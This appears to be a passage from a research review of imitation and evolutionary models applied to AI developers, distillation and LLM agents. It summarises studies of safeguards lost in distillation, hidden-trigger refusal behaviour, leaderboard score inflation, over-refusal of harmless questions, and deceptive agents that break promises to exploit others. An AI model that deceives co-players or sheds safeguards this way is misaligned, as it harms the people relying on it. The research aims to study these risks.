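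### How well does the proportional rule fit?

Under pairwise proportional imitation, each developer would compare its payoff with that of another developer chosen at random. If the other developer's payoff were higher, the first would copy the other's model exactly, with a probability proportional to the gap.

AI developers' observations of each other are far from random. Schlag's theorem assumes symmetric observation, meaning that one developer is as likely to observe a second as the second is to observe the first. But everyone who reads a leaderboard sees the same few models at the top, and the developers of those models have less reason to study the ones below.

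In the equations, the payoff is whatever number people compare before they copy. A benchmark score can therefore serve as the payoff if developers act on it, even though they earn their money from customers. The heavy use of official releases suggests that many people choose models by the developer's reputation instead, which is closer to prestige bias.

It is harder to tell whether copying depends on the size of the gap. The Hugging Face studies don't measure this, and the best clue comes from Anthropic, which reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The imitate-the-best rule would predict such a quick move to the newest leader, but a large enough improvement would also attract many proportional imitators. This is also a single case, described by the accuser.

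Finally, copies are inexact. Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent and 23% had a different task. Developers tend to make the same kinds of change, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English, so two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. In evolutionary models, by contrast, mutation is usually random. Distillation is even less exact than fine-tuning, since developers can mix the outputs of several teachers with their own data.

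The "imitate the best" rule seems to describe how developers choose what to copy better than the proportional rule does, mainly because they can all see which model scores highest. It is no better at describing the result of copying, because both rules assume that whoever copies a strategy then uses exactly that strategy.

### When scores mislead

If everyone copies the top model, it matters whether that model is really the best. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it ranked 173 models and two shared first place with 79.2%. A model that comes first among so many has probably been lucky with the choice of tasks, and Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score.

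That error is small, but so are the leads between models. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were below 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the 500 tasks, the third-placed model came first 26% of the time, compared with 30.5% and 29% for the top two. They put 13 models in a leading group that the benchmark can't reliably rank.

Under the "imitate the best" rule, this kind of luck determines which model everybody copies. Proportional imitators with a copying rate of 1/100 per point would have a less than 1% chance of copying a model that was 0.9 points ahead.

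Developers can also raise their own scores. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

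Training on Arena data helps as well. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of this data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Its win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training set. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The proportional rule offers no protection against these practices, because the errors consistently favour the companies that test and train the most.

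### A trait that the scores leave out

Even accurate scores cover only part of what a model does. Suppose that every developer builds on one of three models and compares only benchmark scores, which don't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests:

| Model | Share | Score | Refusal rate | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.309 |
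| 3 | 0.200 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.226 |

The average score is 67. Under the proportional rule with a copying rate of 1/100, the share of model 3 grows by 0.2 × (80 − 67)/100 = 0.026. The average refusal rate starts at

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.810

and falls to 0.801 in one round. The change is the copying rate times the covariance between score and refusal, which is −0.87. After ten rounds the average is 0.713, and in the long run it approaches 0.6, although no developer has ever looked at refusal.

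Suppose instead that developers imitate the best, and a tenth of them revise in each round. The average then falls to 0.789 in the first round. It would fall just as fast if model 3 scored only 71, because the size of the lead makes no difference under this rule. Under the proportional rule, the smaller lead would reduce the first-round fall from 0.009 to 0.005.

Copying can spread safety equally well. If model 1 refuses 60% of harmful requests and model 3 refuses 90%, the average refusal rate under the proportional rule rises from 72.0% to 73.0% in one round and eventually approaches 90%.

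So far the copies have been exact, but Price's equation also has a second term for changes that happen during copying. In the reversed example, 4.1% of developers switch models in the first round. If each of their new models had a refusal rate 0.25 below that of the model it copied, the average refusal rate would fall slightly, to 0.719, even though the safest model scores best.

These figures are invented. To predict what happens to real models, we would need to know how scores correlate with refusal rates among the models that developers copy, and how much of a model's tendency to refuse carries over to its copies. Distillation experiments address only the second question.

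Hugging Face records show changes in other traits that benchmarks don't measure. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, so some documentation is lost in copying. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Copying may have contributed to that fall, but so may new models whose developers copied nobody, and download figures don't separate the two.

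### What distillation passes on

Anthropic predicts that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Experiments, mostly with small models, suggest that whether the safeguards carry over depends on the teacher, the student and the training method.

A student model can become less safe even when it learns from a safe teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (the teachers) into smaller ones (the students), using only harmless instructions. All the models had already been trained for safety, but after distillation the students complied with more harmful requests on most tests. On one test, the Gemma student's compliance rate rose from 16% to 51% when the training examples were formatted as chats, but only to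 19% when they were plain text.

The teacher wasn't necessarily the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat-formatted data, without a teacher, raised the Gemma student's rate to 53%. On another test, though, the Llama student's rate rose from 12% to 40% with a teacher and only to 23% without one.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, isolated the teacher's influence by training two versions of the same Qwen model, one to accept risks to people when pursuing a goal and the other to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, all unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen trained student models on only the correct answers.

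In scenarios where a business goal conflicted with human safety, the student from the Granite family that had learned from the cautious teacher avoided harm 52% of the time, and the one that had learned from the other teacher did so 28% of the time. Both students scored 64% on new questions of the kind they had trained on, so a developer who looked only at that score could not have told them apart.

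The effect was weaker with teachers from the Mistral family, and one pair of their students hardly differed. Students of the two kinds of teacher also did not differ consistently in how often they refused harmful requests, but their teachers hardly differed in this either, so they had little difference to pass on.

Some traits can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model instructed to love cats write sequences of numbers. Another model, trained only on those numbers, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the model's background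 instructions differed between training and testing.

Hidden transmission can also affect safety. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher model's tendency to refuse, then trained students on its answers to harmless questions. The students inherited part of this loss of refusal, and Qwen students inherited more of it than Llama students. Teacher and student always came from the same family, and the students were trained with a form of LoRA, so the result may not apply when a company distils a rival's model using a different method.

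Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions seems harder to transmit. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teacher models refused requests whenever a hidden trigger was present. Student models trained only on the teacher's text picked up little of this behaviour, while those also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words could pick up substantially more. Benchmark-related behaviour transferred under both kinds of training, which suggests that a student can match its teacher's scores without behaving like the teacher in unusual situations.

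Safety-related traits also don't all move in the same direction. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, versus 4.9% for the others. They also refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, versus 0.5%, but leaked less private information. The example of the three models uses a single refusal rate, which would not capture most of these differences.

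Developers can also use distillation to make a model safer. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused almost every request, including harmless ones, but its student became safer without refusing harmless requests. Repairing a model after distillation may be harder. Tang and Yen gave their student models further training in avoiding harm. The student of the harm-accepting teacher improved, but it still avoided harm less often than a student of the unmodified teacher given the same training.

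## What do imitation models say about safety in AI development races?

If an AI developer skips safety work and gets ahead, others may imitate it and start skipping safety work too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built an evolutionary model of this process in *To regulate or not*, and several later studies extend it.

### The race model

Two developers race to complete W steps. The winner gets a prize B, which they split if they finish together. In each round, they also share a smaller benefit b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability p_r, the risk of disaster. It also earns nothing in any round when inspectors catch it.

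The population has 100 developers, who race in random pairs. They compare average payoffs per round, copy one another under the Fermi rule, and very rarely try a random strategy.

Suppose that s is 1.5 and that the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the earnings along the way. Leaving those earnings out, the payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
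|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

If everyone is safe, each developer earns 50. If everyone is unsafe, each earns 75 × (1 − p_r), which is less than 50 when p_r is above 1/3. To find which strategy prevails in the long run, we compare average payoffs when half the population is safe, as in the test for risk dominance. Safe developers then earn 25 and unsafe ones earn 112.5 × (1 − p_r), so safety prevails only if p_r is above 0.78. For any speed s, the two thresholds for p_r are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

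| Risk of disaster | Developers earn more if all are | Copying favours in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the middle row the dilemma zone and argue that, in a short race, regulation helps only there. The zone widens when more developers compete for each prize. With five developers in each race, its upper boundary rises to 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

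The last row describes the long run, which may take a very long time to reach. Under the replicator equation, all-safe and all-unsafe are both stable when the risk p_r is above 2/3, as in the stag hunt. When p_r is 0.9, safe conduct spreads only if at least 18% of developers already practise it.

The first row depends on the model measuring earnings per round. Unsafe developers finish sooner, so the same prize gives them more per round. This measure makes sense if they can start another race straight away. If developers instead compared total earnings from one race, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones and might lose it, so there would be almost no risk level at which they all gained from being unsafe. The dilemma zone would then run from almost zero to 0.67.

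In a very long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid disaster. Without inspections, developers as a group therefore earn more by being unsafe when p_r is below 0.5. But conditionally safe developers, who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, prevail over unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, copying makes developers more cautious than is good for their profits, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in that range.

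That advice is based only on the developers' payoffs. In an extension, a disaster also destroys part or all of a safe rival's earnings, but customers and bystanders are still left out. If disasters harm them too, the case for encouraging risk is weaker or disappears.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* applies the Fermi rule to voluntary ethics guidelines. Researchers work in groups, and each one who complies gives up a fraction c of an endowment. If too few comply, everyone in the group loses a fraction m with probability r. Complying therefore benefits a researcher only if r × m × (the chance that their compliance is decisive) exceeds c. If half the population complies and a group needs half its members to do so, that chance is 37.5% in a group of four but only 18% in a group of 20. The paper recommends seeking agreement in small groups, where complying requires little sacrifice and people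 take the risk seriously.

### Well-connected developers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where they race against their neighbours and copy them. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly differ from those in a fully mixed population. On networks of 1,000 developers in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, unsafe conduct becomes much less common in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear.

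The payoffs suggest why. Hubs take part in many races and add up the payoffs, so a successful hub earns far more in total than its neighbours, and they copy it. At a disaster risk of 0.5, an unsafe hub earns 75 per race against safe neighbours but only 37.5 once they have copied it, while a safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 50.

When the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the benefit almost vanished. The result therefore depends on small developers copying large ones because the large ones earn more in total, even if they do no better in each market.

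The researchers also made some developers always choose safety, starting with the best connected. In short races inside the dilemma zone, a few of these developers moved much of the population towards safety. In very long races, fixing only the best-connected developer's choice usually led all 1,000 developers to choose safety, even where they would have earned more as a group by taking risks.

These simulations set β to 1, partly because laboratory experiments had found similar values. But the same β has a much stronger effect here because the payoffs are larger numbers. A payoff gap of 10 makes the probability of copying 99.995%, and most gaps are larger, so the simulated developers are far more sensitive to payoffs than the students in the lattice experiment were.

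### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race online for money. They analysed 172 pairs, each of which played one race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The round payoffs were those of the long race above: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if their choices differed, 2.4 for the player who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the player who chose Safe.

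After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got half each. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

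For players who never change their choice, the expected earnings are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher levels, a pair does much better if both always choose Safe. But a player can beat an opponent who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once. Over nine rounds, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even at the highest level.

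Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main predictions. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, and expected people's choices among gambles to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels.

They added the 10% condition later, and the figure there was 64%. The difference is significant in a simple comparison of players, which treats two people in the same race as independent, but not in regressions that allow for this and for players' backgrounds. The conditions also ran at different times and with different mixes of people. In the 10% condition, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition.

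The remaining findings come from exploratory analysis. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The increase is smaller in a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that model, when a player's own last move was Safe, the odds were about a third higher after an opponent's Unsafe move, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.057).

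The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048 and 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead is to raise those odds. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, since players who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead.

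### Fitting a copying model

To interpret these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of 100 players who use the Fermi rule to switch among four strategies. One strategy always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

In the reference setting, β is 2 and the mutation rate is 0.02. Payoffs are totals for a whole race, and a strategy that earns 3 points more is copied with a probability above 99%. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most common strategy is to always play Unsafe. At 60% it is the copier that starts with Unsafe, and at 90% it is the copier that starts with Safe. Such a population plays Unsafe nearly all the time at the lowest risk and hardly ever at the highest, whereas the participants' average rate of Unsafe play ranged only from 56% to 64%.

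The best fit has a β of 0.01, with mutation fixed at 0.05. At this β, an observer copies a strategy that earns 50 points more with probability 62%, and one that earns 50 points less with probability 38%. Payoffs barely affect a single decision to copy, but they still have some influence across many revisions.

A population like this would play Unsafe about half the time even if payoffs had no effect. Mutation alone keeps the four strategies equally common on average, and an even mix produces exactly 50% Unsafe choices at every risk level. That leaves only 6 to 14 percentage points for the model to explain, across three averages, two of which are almost the same. Almost any account in which people choose erratically and lean slightly towards Unsafe would fit about as well.

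Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition because an updated version of the model implied a clearer difference there, and the difference went in the expected direction. This is some evidence for the model, but people who just took more risks when the penalty was less likely would have produced the same difference.

The larger difficulty is that participants had no chance to imitate in the model's sense. The simulated players see how well other strategies do across the population and adopt one for their next races. The participants played a single race and saw only their opponent. When they matched an Unsafe move, they may have been retaliating or trying not to lose the prize. Copying an opponent's last move is part of a strategy for playing the race, whereas the Fermi rule describes how people change strategies. To test the rule, an experiment would have to let people play several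 races and show them between races how others had done.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. They treated the evolutionary predictions only as a rough benchmark, because language models playing one another are not samples from an evolving population. The same is true of the human pairs. They also found that a language model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, so a plausible series of moves doesn't show that it understood the game.

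### A hundred developers or a handful

Researchers who use these models don't present them as forecasts. Han and colleagues argue that data on AI races are hard to obtain, and that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is already in wide use. A model can at least show the conditions under which a policy might help or backfire. *To Regulate or Not*, the version published in 2020, adds that believing in a race can have real consequences whether or not there is one.

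The models assume many similar developers who can see one another's payoffs and repeatedly revise their conduct. These assumptions may fit some parts of the industry. According to an article in The Conversation, there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, from marketing software to military hardware. But only a few firms compete at the frontier, and the number of competitors affects the outcome.

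Suppose there are only five developers in total and they care only about the prize. If they race in pairs, the risk above which safe conduct prevails rises from 0.78 to 0.85. If all five compete in the same race, safe conduct does not prevail at any risk short of certain disaster. Whenever some are safe and others unsafe, an unsafe developer wins the prize and the safe ones get nothing, so unsafe conduct always has the higher expected payoff. Firms in a Cournot market that copy their direct rivals compete away their profits for a similar reason.

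The models also assume that developers compare expected payoffs, which include disasters that haven't happened yet, whereas real firms can observe only results so far. At a disaster risk of 0.8, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 30 on average, but one time in five it earns 150, and other firms are likely to notice that result. No firm could learn from a disaster that put them all out of business.

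A few large firms may also think ahead instead of copying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two such firms. The paper was prompted by calls from the heads of AI companies in September 2026 to slow development. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

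When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Imitators would behave differently, because in this model the firm with the more advanced technology always earns more until a disaster happens. A firm that copied its more profitable rival would therefore always copy a firm that had raced ahead.

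Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

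## What happens when users copy the AI agents that earn most?

AI users also copy one another. Someone who sees a colleague's assistant getting better results can switch to the same model and give it the same instructions. When assistants compete for a shared resource, the choice that is best for each user individually may leave all the users worse off.

### Five hundred users and their assistants

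Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users copying the agents that earn most. They used three language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to devise strategies that were either selfish or collective (putting the group first), and then to turn each strategy into a short program. The programs played the games without further input from the models, so running hundreds of them together took little compute.

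Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the programs saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, each player contributes 1 or keeps it. The group doubles the contributions and shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Those who don't contribute also keep 1.
- In the shared-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and can take a little or twice as much. If everybody takes the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left to regrow.

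The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and a type of instruction. In each generation, their programs played about four games in random groups. Every user then compared payoffs with one other user chosen at random and used the Fermi rule with β = 1 to decide whether to copy them. Users who copied adopted the other user's model and type of instruction but received a new program of that kind, because people seldom know exactly what rules their assistant follows. Each user's model and type of instruction each had a 0.25% chance of mutating per generation.

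Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare measured from 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows to 100% for the highest:

| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
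| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs had no effect on copying, mutation would keep collective instructions at 50% on average. Copying therefore favoured selfish instructions in five of the six cases and only slightly favoured collective ones in the sixth.

The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better a result than the 4% in the public goods game. Welfare in the collective-risk game is 24% even if nobody ever contributes, because the lowest possible total comes when the group falls one contributor short of the target and wastes every contribution it made.

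The programs that spread did not do well in groups of their own kind. In groups of 64, users of selfish GPT programs made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. But a public goods group whose members all used these programs earned almost the lowest possible total. Selfish Gemini programs cooperated more and did much better in groups of their own kind, but only 16% of users had them at the end of the public goods simulations with large groups.

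### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped collective instructions spread in small groups. If half the users have collective instructions, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, while a random group of 64 almost never does. When all-collective groups earn far more than the others, other users copy their members, even if collective users in mixed groups earn less than selfish ones.

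The programs have to respond to one another for this effect to occur, because random grouping alone can't produce it. If collective programs in the public goods game always contributed, they would earn 0.5 less per round on average than those who kept their money, however many collective users there were. This is because, in a group of four, each contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor.

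For example, suppose that collective programs contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if everyone else in the group contributed in the round before. Gemini's collective programs came closest to this rule in Willis and colleagues' tests with four players. Selfish programs in this example never contribute. Over 20 rounds, a group of four collective programs earns 40 each. In any mixed group, contributions stop after the first round. If x is the share of collective users, their average payoff minus that of selfish users is

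19x³ − 0.5

This is positive when x is above about 30%. In groups of 64, the exponent is 63 instead of 3 and the cost of the first contribution is 0.97, so the threshold rises to about 95%. A more forgiving rule would keep contributions going in mixed groups, but selfish members would then collect their share without contributing.

The cooperation ceiling of one half for rules that look at others' payoffs doesn't apply here, because the users play in many separate groups.

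Willis and colleagues also let each user play 16 games per generation instead of four, which makes lucky groupings matter less. Welfare changed by at most two percentage points. That fits an explanation based on average payoffs. At the payoff gaps in this model, the Fermi rule's response is nearly proportional to the gap, and luck mostly averages out.

### How strongly payoffs affected copying

Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before users compared them, so the largest possible gap was 1. At β = 1, even that gap gives net copying of only 0.46, and most gaps were much smaller.

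Weak selection can decide the outcome when it acts for 2,000 generations. In public goods groups of 64, users whose programs always contributed would earn less than users whose programs never did, by about a third of the payoff range. Net copying away from them would be about 0.16, and mutation would keep their share at only about 1.5%. Collective users actually had a share of 11%, probably because most of their programs stopped contributing when surrounded by selfish ones and so lost little.

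Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with a lower and a higher β. The ranges cover the three games:

| β | Net copying at the largest gap | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 26–61% | 67–83% | 23–36% | 19–26% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 18–56% | 57–91% | 9–19% | 4–23% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 12–24% | 49–94% | 3–6% | 1–24% |

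Large groups did badly at every selection strength β. In small groups, stronger selection didn't always lower welfare. In the shared-resource game at β = 4, only 12% of users had collective instructions. Welfare was still 94% because 87% used selfish Gemini programs, which manage the resource well in groups of four.

The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and everything else users care about besides payoffs. So Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to where copying would lead, and don't predict whether or how fast real users will get there.

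### Large groups and large populations

A large population can help cooperation even though large groups hurt it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Here the models chose each move themselves.

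Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in mixed groups and then calculated which model would prevail under the Fermi rule with very rare mutation. In a population of six, the size of one group, Qwen3-235B would prevail. It usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Everybody in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff. When the catastrophe had a 90% probability, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

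In a population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share, prevailed at moderate and high risk. Agents in this population also compare themselves with members of other groups, and those in successful groups keep their savings. Firms that copy competitors in other markets avoid the worst of Cournot competition for a similar reason. The Gemini result did not hold under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the leading models. They also set β to 1, but measured payoffs in units of the game, so a lead of just 2 units gives net copying of 0.76.

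Playing in pairs also helps cooperation, because a cooperator can withdraw cooperation from a particular defector. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated a Moran process with 12 agents. When the three types started equally common and agents made no errors, cooperation was the most frequent outcome for ten of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and agents sometimes took the wrong action by mistake, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from chance alone.

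### Selection or rewriting?

In these simulations, mutation is equally likely to go in either direction. A language model that rewrites the strategies may make some changes more often than others, and the result can look like the effect of selection.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and received 100 units for any answer. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions that Claude had rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.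 No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback.

A third version had no payments. Two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, and Claude rewrote the instructions of randomly chosen survivors. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
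| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the third version, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, so rewriting may explain up to half of the rise from 37% to 94% with fines. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant in ten runs (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). It also probably overstates how much rewriting contributed in the version with fines, because the version without selection replaced agents almost three times as often. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than without selection.

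When agents paid for tokens, accuracy fell 27 points from where it began but ended 57 points below the control without selection, so selection's effect looks stronger when measured against the control. Agents that wrote less survived longer but also made more mistakes, so accuracy fell along with token use even though nothing rewarded mistakes directly. The covariance term in Price's equation captures this effect, in which a useful trait disappears because it goes with an expensive one.

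In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a game in which they could donate resources to one another. After each generation, the half that had earned the most survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell among those based on GPT-4o.

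Copying the agents that earned most could have produced these changes. But a model might also tend to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it reads advice, no matter whose, and other models might tend to write less generous ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, that their design could not rule out such a bias. A control with randomly chosen survivors would show how much cooperation changes without selection for earnings.

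### The replicator equation for types of agent

Other researchers measure what different types of agent earn against each other and put the payoffs into the replicator equation. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* for three types of agent based on the model Gemma 3. Neutral agents tried to earn as much as possible, benevolent ones had instructions not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive ones had instructions to mislead. Pairs played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which one action in ten misfired. Each agent earned 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

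When the agents could send messages, their average payoffs per round were:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earned the most against every type, so they take over the population under the replicator equation. Their lead over neutral agents was sometimes tiny, and each payoff came from only 15 games, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled the games 2,000 times. A benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. In games without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of samples, a deceptive one in 26% and a benevolent one in 21%.

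Messages helped honest agents recover after an action misfired, because the agents could say that they had meant to cooperate. But the takeover by benevolent agents would not make the population richer, because they earned only 1.90 when playing each other, compared with 2.33 for neutral agents playing each other. Even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds.

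In a four-player game with a common resource, messages helped deceivers instead. Players could harvest apples or clean up pollution, and cleaning benefited everyone. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agents often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others could not exclude them from the apples. If members of such a group copied whoever earned most, deception would spread.

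The outcome also depends on the game in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), where agents write programs that can read their opponent's program before playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents is stable under the replicator equation, and so is a population of only deceptive ones. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those told simply to maximise their payoff take over from almost any starting mix.

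These analyses assume copying rather than observe it. Researchers fix each agent's type in its prompt, so a deceptive agent can't become benevolent after seeing benevolent agents earn more. The payoffs are measured, but the arrows showing one type replacing another are calculated from the equation. In the simulations by Willis, Huynh and Zúñiga Bolívar, all the copying is also calculated with a formula.

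### Do the agents themselves copy?

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that language-model agents without instructions to cooperate shared information through files and considered whether a peer's information was relevant to their own task. Such social learning need not involve copying whoever earns most. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple rule-following agents are programmed to copy others based on payoffs, while language-model agents adjust to what they observe and vote on shared norms.

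*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) measured copying in groups of 16 agents running gpt-oss-120b. The agents spent 15 rounds searching a grid for the point with the highest payoff, and each saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. A choice counted as copying if it fell within three cells of any neighbour's previous choice. Agents copied in 77% of rounds, or 86% if they had started at random points. People in an earlier version of the experiment copied in 54% of rounds.

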